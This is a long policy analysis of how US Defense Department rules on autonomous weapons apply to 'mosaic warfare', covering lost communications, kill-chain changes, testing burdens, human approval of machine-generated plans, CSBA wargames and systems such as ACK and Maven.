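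Suppose jamming splits the force in the strait. The admiral can still reach the frigate and the shore battery, but the missile boat and the radar boat can reach only the patrol aircraft, where the senior officer is a lieutenant. The lieutenant now commands both boats but never approved the plan they are carrying out. The 2023 directive requires attacks to be consistent with "commander and operator intentions", but it does not specify whose intentions count when command passes to someone else. The safest rule would let the lieutenant tighten the admiral's limits but not loosen them, which would require the boats to store those limits on board.

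The shore battery and the missile boat can also predict each other's actions incorrectly. If each predicts that the other will sink the destroyer, neither fires. If each predicts that the other will hold fire, both fire, and the second missile may arrive when other ships are already picking up survivors.

CSBA's wargames provide little evidence about a complete loss of contact. They included enemy jamming, but CSBA assumed that at least one unit in a mosaic force could periodically receive direction from the commander and that the units' different radio systems could work together.

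### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected.

Under the 2012 rule, a missile boat with orders to sink a particular destroyer could carry on after losing contact, but it could not attack another warship nearby. Just Security gives real examples of both kinds of behavior. If the link failed, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, could keep pursuing a target an operator had already selected, which the rule allowed. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack targets by itself where jamming prevents radio control, which the rule did not allow a semi-autonomous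 weapon to do.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of attack took place. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. A record of what an operator selected before launch could help settle such a dispute.

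The 2012 rule was part of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon that did not meet it would have needed senior review. The rule did not stop senior officials from approving an autonomous weapon that would keep searching for targets after it lost contact. It also did not cover weapons on crewed ships, presumably because the crew could choose the targets.

Militaries have a strong incentive to build weapons that can fight without a link to an operator. CSIS notes that most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous connection, and that most become useless when jamming, terrain or distance breaks it.

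### What the 2023 directive still requires

The Department of Defense left the lost-communications rule out of the 2023 directive, but other provisions apply to some of the same cases. If the Navy designed the missile boat to start hunting for ships whenever it lost contact, that would be an autonomous mode, and the boat would need senior review. The directive also counts broken communications as a cause of failure, and designers must make failures less likely and less harmful.

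The rule on time, area and other limits still applies. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get more input from an operator, so if it cannot stay within the limits, it has to break off the attack.

However, limits on time and area do not control which ship the weapon attacks. If the missile boat loses contact at 3 a.m. and attacks an unlisted warship in the strait at 4 a.m., the attack is still within the permitted area and four hours before the 8 a.m. deadline. It would break the rule only if the admiral also intended to limit the target, such as to "this destroyer and no other ship".

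The omission probably matters most for weapons not intended to work autonomously. The 2012 directive specifically required designers to prevent a lost link from leading to attacks on new targets. Under the 2023 directive, this is one of many possible failures that they must reduce to an acceptable level. A careful team would test for it anyway, but a rushed team could more easily overlook it.

The missile boat's automatic defensive gun is exempt from senior review because a sailor supervises it, but if jamming cuts off that sailor, nobody can stop it. The gun would probably still count as operator-supervised, because the definition depends on whether designers gave operators the ability to intervene. The directive does not expressly require the gun to stop firing when the link fails. Such a requirement would protect a friendly aircraft that strayed too close, but it would also let an enemy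 disable the gun by jamming the link.

### No public reason for the omission

The Pentagon does not appear to have explained publicly why it dropped the rule. At the January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official explained several other changes. According to Human Rights Watch, the official said "will" had replaced "shall" to follow the department's style guide, and "manned" and "unmanned" had been removed deliberately. The group's review does not mention the lost-communications rule, and neither do Scharre's annotations, which cover only the main changes.

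Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, called the new directive "not a major policy change". This suggests that the drafters may have considered the old rule redundant, since they had added a requirement to review any non-exempt weapon with an autonomous mode. Or they may have wanted uncrewed weapons to have more freedom when communications links fail, which would fit the new exemptions for networked defense and for defending uncrewed vehicles.

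The first explanation seems more likely, but the text is consistent with both. If the rule was merely redundant, the Pentagon could restore it in the next revision with little downside.

### Swapping units during a mission

In a mosaic force, even a simple drone might act as a sensor, a decoy or a radio relay, and change roles in flight. Clark and colleagues suggest that commanders may approve plans more quickly because they can easily modify them during the operation. But an officer who expects to fix a plan later may not read it closely, and the software may change it before the officer looks again.

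The study does not specify who must approve changes to the kill chain during a mission. In the wargames, players planned in turns that each represented two to six hours, and saw the results before planning the next turn. In a real battle, however, the control system might rearrange the chain several times between human decisions.

Whether the chain keeps its category depends on what changes. Suppose an operator has selected a destroyer, and Drone A is tracking it for the shore battery. If the enemy shoots down Drone A and the radar boat takes over the tracking, the chain is still semi-autonomous because the target is the ship the operator selected.

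The danger arises when the drone hands the target over to the radar boat. The drone's camera may have shown the destroyer's hull number, but the radar shows only a blip. A ship at 20 knots can travel about 3.3 nautical miles in ten minutes, so after a ten-minute gap in tracking it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square nautical miles. After 20 minutes, the circle covers about 140 square nautical miles. The more ships there are inside it, the greater the risk that the radar boat will direct the missile at the wrong one.

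Replacing the weapon doesn't change the category either, as long as the new weapon attacks only the same destroyer. But the tactics that keep other ships out of a homing missile's view depend on the missile. If the missile boat replaces the shore battery, its missile may have a different seeker, approach from another direction and take longer to arrive, so someone has to reassess the risk.

Replacing a command node can change a kill chain's category even if the task and the weapon stay the same. Suppose the admiral has ordered attacks on any enemy warship, and an officer on the frigate checks each ship before ordering the battery to fire. The officer selects the targets, so the chain is semi-autonomous. If the frigate loses contact and the control system sends the radar data through an uncrewed relay straight to the battery's automatic launcher, software selects the targets and the chain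 is autonomous. On the admiral's screen, this might look like routine rerouting.

### Switching to a new target

Suppose the destroyer turns back, and the control system redirects the missile to an enemy frigate that has just entered the strait. The chain stays semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the frigate. If the software selects it, the chain is autonomous and needs senior review.

The admiral could avoid this by having an operator enter several ships in order of priority. The software could then move to the second ship if the first turned back, but it could not add a ship to the list.

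Groups of targets are harder because they can break up. Just Security describes a commander who launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Just Security argues that such a search might break the link to the original human judgment, and that the commander's responsibility for an unlawful attack is also unclear.

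One reasonable test is whether sensors have tracked each tank since the commander selected the formation. If they have, the drones are still attacking members of that formation. If they have lost track of any, the drones can only look for tanks that resemble the missing ones, which is closer to attacking a class of targets. The directive does not include this test or specify how long a selection lasts.

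The table assumes, as in the classification cases above, that the whole chain counts as one weapon system.

| Change during the mission | Who selects the target? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor tracks the same named ship | An operator, before the change | Semi-autonomous |
| A new weapon attacks the same named ship | An operator, before the change | Semi-autonomous |
| Software replaces the officer who checks each ship | Software | Autonomous |
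| The chain switches to another ship on an operator's list | An operator, before the change | Semi-autonomous |
| The chain switches to an unlisted ship without an operator | Software | Autonomous |
| Drones pursue a group that has scattered | An operator, if sensors have tracked each member | **Disputed** |

If the designers gave the system the ability to switch to unlisted targets, it had an autonomous mode before the mission began, and the Navy should have submitted it for senior review.

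### When an approved weapon needs a new review

Senior officials cannot review a chain during a mission, so an approval has to cover later changes in advance. A modified weapon falls outside the scope of the approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ too substantially from those approved. Scharre calls this rule a "particularly consequential addition" because it indicates which modifications require another review.

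A new combination of units is not among these triggers. Replacing Drone A with the radar boat changes neither the mission nor the intended targets. It might change the algorithms if the radar boat uses different software to recognize warships and that software counts as part of the weapon system. Moving the same force from a quiet strait to a crowded port would more clearly be a trigger, because the environment would change.

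Machine learning makes the rule on algorithms hard to apply. The control system's recommendations could change every time programmers retrain it. The directive encourages quick updates by requiring testers to confirm that a weapon's AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". But a hundred small updates might add up to a substantial change, even if none of them would require a review on its own.

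The triggers apply only to modified versions of a weapon. If the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy against an unmodified weapon, the directive relies on monitoring instead. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which don't go through senior approval.

### Operating states and emergent behavior

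The directive's testing rules use the terms "operating state" and "state transition matrix". An operating state is a system's status at a given moment. A simple missile launcher might have four: standby, tracking, ready and firing. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. The launcher's matrix would have 4 × 4 = 16 entries, and might allow it to go from ready to firing but not directly from standby to firing.

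After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order more tests of each new state. If the transition matrix, which defines how the system moves between states, changes, the whole system may need testing again.

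The 2012 directive required integrated testing of every new or revised state. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate and tailored" testing, as the director requires. It also no longer prescribes a method for testing software, which Scharre considers an important improvement because the technology changes quickly. But two programs could now make similar changes and receive very different amounts of testing.

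Neither version specifies whether a new sensor or command node puts a weapon in a new operating state. If it does, a mosaic force could enter new states throughout a mission. If it doesn't, the testing rules might fail to cover the feature that most distinguishes a mosaic force from an ordinary one.

Testing each unit separately can miss emergent behavior. Suppose a blip in the strait is equally likely to be a warship or a fishing boat. Drone A takes a picture that is three times as likely if the blip is a warship, which raises the probability of a warship to 75 percent. The radar boat passes on this report as if it were its own sighting. Software that treats the two reports as independent would calculate odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If a third unit repeats the report, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. Every unit may have worked as designed, but the network's estimate rose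 from 75 to 96 percent when the only evidence was still one ambiguous picture.

Changes to the kill chain also make training difficult. The Congressional Research Service highlights a requirement for training and doctrine that help commanders and operators understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Nobody can practice with a combination of systems that the software first assembles during a battle, so training would have to cover the rules the software follows when it changes the chain.

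### How many combinations there are to test

Suppose a mosaic force has 6 sensors, 4 command nodes and 8 weapons, and a kill chain needs one of each. The force can form 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 possible chains. Adding two of each kind raises that to 8 × 6 × 10 = 480. Increasing the number of units by a third, from 18 to 24, therefore increases the number of possible chains by 150 percent.

To be 95 percent confident that a chain fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers would need to run it 299 times in a row without a failure. Testing every chain to that standard would take 57,408 trials for the smaller force and 143,520 for the larger one.

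The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not set a figure like 1 percent. Scharre expected this work to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be.

Changes during a mission add to the problem because a fault might appear only when one chain turns into another. In any of the 192 chains, the control system could replace the sensor in 5 ways, the command node in 3 or the weapon in 7. That is 15 single swaps per chain, or 192 × 15 = 2,880 swaps to check. The larger force has 480 × 21 = 10,080.

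Simulation could do much of this work, and the directive calls for automated tools such as modeling and simulation "whenever feasible". But a simulation can reveal only the problems that its model allows for. If the model omits the way the radar boat repeats other units' reports, running more trials will not reveal the false certainty described above.

There is also political pressure to field these weapons faster. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary on June 12, 2026, expressing concern about a rapid update to the directive and asking what would reduce the risks if the revision cut back testing.

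### The complexity score

CSBA treated the same growth in combinations as an advantage. It gave each force package in the wargames a complexity score, the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains. The score for 192 chains is about 5.3, and for 480 chains about 6.2.

Because the score is logarithmic, it grows by only about 17 percent here while the number of chains grows by 150 percent. This may be a reasonable measure of the enemy's difficulty, because an enemy can prepare one defense against many similar chains. But it would be a misleading measure of the testers' workload if they had to test every chain, because that workload would grow with the number of chains.

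In the third wargame, most mosaic force packages scored higher on complexity than most traditional ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not show whether this complexity worsened the enemy's decisions, because the enemy mostly followed a script. The extra work for testers is therefore easier to demonstrate than the military benefit.

### Approving limits instead of combinations

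Senior officials could approve limits on what any chain may do, instead of approving each chain. For the strait, the limits might be:

- attack only ships that an operator has listed
- stay inside a marked area and stop at 8 a.m.
- confirm each ship's identity with a camera before firing
- hold fire if the last confirmed sighting is more than five minutes old

The directive seems to allow this. Whether a modified weapon needs a new review depends on the scope of the earlier approval, and the reviewers could define that scope by the system's behavior. The control system could then replace Drone A with Drone B without another review, but not with the radar boat unless another unit's camera confirmed the ship's identity.

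A separate program could check every proposed chain against the limits and block any that broke them. It could be much simpler than the control system, so testers could examine it more thoroughly, and it would not need to change whenever programmers retrained the planning software.

The main objection is that the checking program would depend on the same sensors. It could reliably tell whether the time was past 8 a.m., but if the camera's software mistook a ferry for a listed destroyer, the program would probably allow the attack. The limits could also be too broad. An approval for "any enemy warship in the western Pacific" would cover almost every combination but give the reviewers little to assess.

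### Testing a sample of the combinations

Testers could also check each unit alone against a common standard and let any units that pass work together. The smaller force would then need 18 sets of tests instead of 192. This would suit a mosaic force, but it would miss problems that arise between units, such as the repeated report.

Software engineers often compromise with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of components but not every full combination. For the smaller force, 48 well-chosen chains would include every pairing of sensor and command node, sensor and weapon, and command node and weapon. The larger force would need 80 chains instead of 480. Testers would then have a chance to find any fault between two units, but they could miss one that occurs only with a particular set of three. If only one of the smaller force's 192 chains had such a fault, there would be a one-in-four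 chance that it was among the 48 tested.

Clark and colleagues suggest judging new systems by how much they improve the whole force in simulations or experiments that cover many situations, because nobody can know in advance which units will work together. This is a sensible way to decide what to buy, but it is less suitable for judging safety, because a system can do well on average and still be dangerous in one combination of units.

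CSIS wants the military to experiment with autonomy in its own training and exercises, and to analyze systematically how the software behaves and where it fails. Exercises would include real radios, weather and tired operators, which simulations tend to simplify. However, American troops would play the enemy, and a real enemy might use jamming or decoys that nobody had thought to try.

The simplest remedy is to test a small number of chains thoroughly and let the control system use only those. With 20 approved chains instead of 192, the complexity score would fall from 5.3 to 3.0, and the force would have fewer ways to recover from losses. But the enemy would not know which 20 the Navy had approved, and might still have to prepare for all 192.

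## Does approving a machine's plan count as appropriate human judgment?

The system that lists four warships for the admiral's approval is probably semi-autonomous, so it probably avoids senior review. It must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", because that design rule covers semi-autonomous weapons too. No senior official would check whether the admiral's approval met this standard, so the Navy would have to judge that itself. This assumes that the whole kill chain counts as one weapon system. If it doesn't, the rule covers only the weapons that fire.

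### What "appropriate levels" means

American officials deliberately left "appropriate" human judgment undefined. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgment changes with where a weapon operates. It also depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is to act and how the weapon might fail. A sailor may need only to switch on a gun that shoots down missiles over open water, but firing a missile into a strait full of ferries requires more checking.

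*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes appropriate judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, which keeps someone accountable and the attack lawful. This differs from having a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who takes part in each attack as it happens. The directive does not use that phrase, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, says the omission was intentional.

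In Horowitz's examples, people make their decisions before the weapon picks a target. With the Navy's Phalanx gun, a commander authorizes its use, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person can handle. With a future air-to-air missile, a commander would authorize force and an operator would launch the missile. It would then find its own target by image recognition, and nobody could call it back.

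A harder case is an uncrewed combat aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. Horowitz thinks the commander who authorizes the mission supplies the judgment and bears the responsibility, provided tests have shown the aircraft can identify the bombers accurately. An autonomous tank would probably need closer supervision and narrower missions, because it would meet more varied targets and circumstances.

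In these examples, the commander judges whether to use force on a mission, which may involve many separate attacks. American papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons are consistent with this. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists several uses of autonomous functions, including attacking particular targets that the commander or operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

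Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore does not determine whether its use meets the standard. An admiral who orders attacks on any enemy warship in an otherwise empty strait might exercise enough judgment without seeing any of the ships. If the strait is crowded and the admiral does not know how the software identified the four ships on its list, approving that list might not be enough.

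### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners would rather require "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN talks that virtually all states wanted people to keep control over the use of force. Some states added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should not be illusory. Since "appropriate" was one of these words, the United States disagrees mostly with the word "control".

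Control can begin well before an attack. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three forms of control that had emerged from the talks. People can limit the weapon, limit the environment in which they use it, or interact with the weapon during use.

Mosaic warfare provides for the first two fairly well, through the commander's choice of forces and the limits in the task orders. It provides less interaction during use because it has no separate step for approving each shot.

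Some advocates consider that missing step the most important one. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts who favor limits on these weapons. They argue that human control should help hold people accountable and ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They want good training and design, but consider it most important to settle what authority a person has in the last interaction with a weapon before it delivers force.

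In the strait, that last interaction comes moments before the launch if an officer on the frigate orders each shot. Otherwise it may be the admiral's approval of the plan at 1:30 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the battery fires at 4:05.

Horowitz explains that the United States opposes "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. An artillery crew, for instance, cannot steer a shell after firing it. This is a good objection to requiring people to supervise every weapon until impact, but a weaker one to requiring a well-informed final decision, since Horowitz's own description of judgment also calls for an informed decision.

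### The case that mosaic command is enough

In mosaic warfare, people choose the tasks, limits, forces and plan. That is at least as much as Horowitz expects of the commander who sends uncrewed aircraft to attack bombers.

The process also fits the American emphasis on intent. A task order is a written record of what the commander wanted, so investigators could later compare it with what the machines did. Commanders rarely leave such an exact record when they instruct their staff in conversation.

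Commanders already approve plans that their staffs wrote. Software could offer several plans where a tired staff might produce only one, and could show how each would change if the enemy were stronger than expected.

Deveraux (2026) argues more broadly in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that people always control lethal autonomous weapons because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, a former Air Force AI ethics officer, who said that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop." In Deveraux's view, the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, which leaves out most of the human work.

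Closing a strait resembles denying ground to an enemy, one of Deveraux's example missions. Armies have long used mines for this. A mine explodes when something sets it off, with nobody watching, so people exercise judgment when they decide where and when to lay it. Militaries have therefore accepted this kind of delegation before, but the precedent is weak evidence of what the directive requires, because the directive excludes mines.

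If designing and tasking a weapon always amounted to control, no weapon could ever lack it, and the directive's rule would have no effect. Deveraux does not leave the matter there, however. The monograph criticizes current policy for covering how the military develops these weapons in detail but giving commanders little guidance on using them, and it proposes rules in four areas:

- **Certification:** the people who plan for and use the weapons would need special training.
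- **Authority:** a lawful planning process by a trained and certified staff would provide the judgment needed to launch. Deveraux warns against reserving this authority for needlessly senior commanders.
- **Restrictions:** planners would complete a checklist and set limits to suit each mission.
- **Accountability:** investigators would examine unintended engagements, and a database could share the lessons, much as the military already does for aviation accidents.

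The rule on authority would support mosaic warfare if a trained staff did the planning, but the control system takes over much of that work. An officer who plans an attack has to look up where the ships are, which weapons can reach them and where the ferries run, while one who reviews a finished plan might look only at its score. To rely on Deveraux's argument, the Navy would need evidence that its officers think about a machine's plan roughly as hard as they would about their own.

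Supporters can also point out that the admiral would have to answer for the attack. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 White House memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. That accountability gives the admiral a strong reason to study the plan, but not the information needed to judge it.

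### The case that approval may be a formality

An admiral can approve a plan without being able to assess it. Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The complaint applies here because, if a kill chain avoids senior review, that decision might fall to the program office that wants to field it. The group concedes that several of the directive's requirements could help keep some human involvement if officials applied them properly.

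Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It blames short decision times, the mismatch between human and machine speeds, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. ARI was writing mainly about people who watch a weapon and can step in, but a commander who has two minutes to approve a plan faces much the same pressures.

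ARI also describes a problem that more time would not fix. When conditions differ from those in its training data, a machine-learning model can give wrong answers with high confidence, and neither the model nor its operator can reliably detect the error. Suppose the software learned to recognize warships from pictures taken in clear weather, and now labels a ferry in fog "enemy warship, 95 percent". If the admiral sees only that label, studying it for an hour would reveal no more than a glance.

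The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses. The rule would be easy to check, but it suits single shots better than plans. Five seconds for a plan with 40 targets is an eighth of a second per target. Requiring five seconds per target, or at least 200 seconds for the whole plan, would be more reasonable, although the officer could spend all of that time looking at labels.

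ARI's other proposal more directly addresses what the officer knows. Before winning a contract, a developer would have to meet standards for explainability, robustness and human oversight, and document the system's known failures and suitable uses. ARI reasons that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system. The directive similarly requires that weapons be designed to allow for human judgment.

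Critics also raised concerns about speed at a September 16 hearing in Washington, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Defenders of mosaic warfare could point out that commanders cannot check everything a human staff tells them either. But an admiral can ask a staff officer how anyone knows that the second ship is a warship, and the officer might admit to having doubts. Software would need some other way for the admiral to question a claim and learn how uncertain it is.

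Clark and colleagues want to free commanders from "crafting tactics to attack specific targets". This may well produce better campaigns, but it would also leave commanders less familiar with individual attacks, and someone has to examine those to notice a ferry on the target list.

Much of the disagreement is about what the person has to judge. Mosaic command easily meets the requirement if the admiral only has to judge that closing the strait justifies force, but if the admiral has to judge the attack on each ship, the plan must come with evidence about each one. The phrase "over the use of force" and Horowitz's examples support the first, broader view, at least for weapons that tests have shown to be reliable.

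For the plan with four listed ships, though, there is good reason to require more. The chain counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids senior review, only because the admiral's approval counts as selecting the targets. The admiral should therefore know enough about each ship to make a real choice.

### How CSBA's wargames worked

The three wargames in the 2020 study are the best-documented test of how people respond to a mosaic control system. CSBA set them in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempted overthrow. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the third, they attacked a network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

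Each game had two American teams with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team used the forces the Pentagon already planned to buy and made its plans much as commanders do today. On the mosaic team, a command cell set the strategy, and three planning cells each received a third of the mosaic units and a simplified control system.

The planning cells could not write their own plans, so they either chose one of the control system's three or changed their inputs and tried again. The umpires then worked out the results with a deterministic model, which always gives the same outcome for the same choices. The enemy followed a script that the umpires could adjust.

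### Whether players accepted the plans

Clark and colleagues set out to test five hypotheses, the first of which was that commanders and planners could come to trust the control system's plans. They found that players quickly accepted the system and most of its proposals, and tended to accept its choices of forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis".

The study attributes this partly to the simplified system, which lacked the modeling and simulation a real control system would have and described the units in very simple terms, leaving players little to analyze.

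Players in the study were willing to consider plans with unusual combinations of forces, but did not always approve them. They often questioned whether such plans would be useful and why particular units were in them. Some asked for detailed descriptions of how the forces would operate, which the system could not provide.

These findings are compatible if players approved familiar-looking plans with little scrutiny and examined strange ones more closely. That would be a natural way to use limited time, but it would not catch every mistake, because a familiar plan can still have the wrong ship on its list.

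### Whether the machine made planning faster

The mosaic teams planned faster than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Clark and colleagues graph the times but do not give them in minutes in the text. In the third game, the traditional team had taken losses and needed to consider its tactics more carefully. It spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time left to plan a sixth.

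Clark and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the control system. Players regarded its plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time refining them, while the traditional team had to match forces to tasks and develop its tactics by hand.

The comparison was uneven. The three mosaic planning cells had more people in total than the traditional team, which may have helped them plan more tasks at once. Clark and colleagues note that the traditional team's smaller size could also have helped it, since a smaller group needs less time to coordinate and agree. Each mosaic cell also planned for only a third of the mosaic units, which probably made its job simpler.

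The traditional team also had no software to predict how a proposed force would perform. Clark and colleagues suggest that such a tool might have sped up the team's planning, though its members would still have had to assemble each force themselves. The games therefore support the claim that a team with a control system can plan quickly, but they do not show how much of the speed came from the machine.

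### What the games can show about judgment

A high acceptance rate does not show whether people are exercising judgment. Suppose a control system proposes 100 plans, ten of which contain a serious error. A careful commander finds and rejects those ten and accepts the other 90. A careless commander also accepts 90 but chooses them at random, so on average nine of the flawed plans are approved.

Determining whether players exercised judgment or simply deferred to the machine requires knowing which plans were bad. Clark and colleagues report that players accepted "most" plans, but not how many errors the players caught or missed. The games were meant to assess trust, and accepting a bad plan because the player trusted it would have counted as evidence of trust.

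The rules may also have encouraged players to accept a plan. Rejecting all three meant more work, while accepting one let the game continue. No live opponent could exploit a careless choice, and no real lives were at risk. A commander with a fuller display might also examine plans more closely than the players could.

Planning times have the same limitation, because they don't show how time was saved. If the software saves half an hour by working out which drone can reach which stretch of water, the commander's judgment is unaffected or even better, because there is more time for it. But it is worse if the half hour was saved by not looking at the targets.

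A better test would plant mistakes in the machine's plans. One plan might send a missile across a ferry route, and another might list a ship that no sensor had seen for 40 minutes. Testers could count how many mistakes officers caught in two minutes, in ten minutes, and with different displays. The test would have to use the software officers would have in the field, because real planning software could produce different results from CSBA's stand-in.

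### A mosaic approval screen under the directive's rules

The Department of Defense requires interfaces that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". The table compares the relevant rules with what the 2020 study describes. The study only outlines the screen, so a finished control system could meet these rules better than the table suggests.

| What the directive requires | What the study describes | Would it comply? |
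|---|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for instance because it shows what they and the system will each do | Plans with scores, and units that act on their own after approval | Only if the screen also shows which attacks will go ahead without another human order |
| Clear feedback on the system's status | Reports of results, failures and new conditions | Partly, because a plan can go out of date while people are reading it |
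| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Commanders can change tasks or forces after an operation starts | Unclear, because the study gives no procedure for stopping one attack |
| Relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain the technology and data | Diagrams of movements, kill chains and communications | Partly, because the diagrams do not explain why the software thinks a ship is hostile |
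| Operators have certified training, and commanders understand the system's limits | Players learned by changing the inputs and comparing the plans | Not yet, because the study sets no training standard |

The rule on explanations matters especially for the admiral. It refers to "relevant personnel", which should include an admiral who approves attacks, even one who does not count as an operator. The directive also ties the necessary safeguards to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a plan to fire missiles in a busy strait should come with better explanations than a plan to jam a radar.

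CSBA's players wanted explanations of which communications a plan needed, how the forces would move and work together, and how much each unit contributed. These would help a commander judge whether a plan was likely to succeed, but they would not show whether the four ships were really enemy warships, except perhaps for the information about which sensors the plan would use.

A screen for the strait could show the latest picture of each ship, when it was taken and by which sensor, and whether a person had checked it. It could mark ferry routes and fishing boats nearby. The admiral could then accept or reject each ship separately. After a rerun, the screen could highlight what had changed, such as the radar boat taking over from Drone A.

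The directive's training rules are stricter for operators than for commanders. The services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment with a system. They must also establish training to help commanders understand what the system can and cannot do, but the directive does not require them to certify commanders. An admiral who is not an operator could therefore approve the plan without certification, and so could a junior officer who takes over when jamming cuts off the admiral. Deveraux's proposal to certify planners as well as users would partly fill this gap.

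Changing the inputs and comparing the results, as CSBA's players did, would be useful training because it teaches officers how the software responds. They would also need practice at finding bad plans. For a weapon that goes to senior review, the reviewers must verify before fielding that tests have "demonstrated" that its interface and training allow appropriate judgment. An exercise with mistakes deliberately planted in the plans could provide that evidence. A semi-autonomous chain would have to meet the same design rule, but no senior official would have to ask for the test results.

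## What has been built, and has any of it had senior review?

The US military already has software that performs some of the control system's functions. DARPA has developed a tool for assembling kill webs, the Maven Smart System helps staffs find targets and match weapons to them, and the Air Force has tested programs that propose attacks within seconds. The Pentagon presents all of these as aids to human decisions, not as weapons. None is publicly known to have gone through senior review.

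### DARPA's kill-web program

DARPA started its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs program, or ACK, in 2018. In its program description, the agency calls ACK a decision aid for mission commanders. The software suggests which sensors, weapons and supporting units could work together against a target, including units from other services. If circumstances change, it can suggest new tasks for them. The commander chooses among the options.

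Much of the problem is organizational. A frigate's captain may not know that an Army battery on the coast has a suitable missile available, or whom to ask for it. ACK would show the battery as an option alongside the Navy's own weapons.

ACK is the closest of these systems to the one Clark and colleagues proposed, but its user already has a target in mind, while a mosaic task order may only be to keep enemy warships out of a strait. If an officer has picked the ship before the software searches for a weapon, the kill chain is semi-autonomous, no matter how many units the software combines.

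DARPA's description gives no trial results, so it does not show how often a suggested kill chain would have worked. ACK was also a research project, and senior review is not required until a system is about to enter formal development. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. That work includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. At the time, it also included some of the military's most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat jets and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships.

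A missile leaves the research phase at a formal decision point, where someone should ask about the directive. Planning software can move from an experiment to a working headquarters with little more than an installation, so officials have fewer occasions to ask.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI find vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Users can examine a detection, nominate it as a target, and match it with a weapon.

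The best-known results come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

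Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that one of the corps's targeting officers could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. The faster pace may be harmless if Maven saved the officer from searching several databases, but not if the officer spent less time looking at the target.

Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30 percent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy, but they are better evidence that performance can depend heavily on the weather. They also leave out how often the software mistook something else for a tank, the error more likely to cause an unintended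 engagement.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tried a program closer to mosaic warfare's control system, which recommended weapons and the order in which to attack. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the program often did worse than people. Moore said people checked the AI's targeting suggestions.

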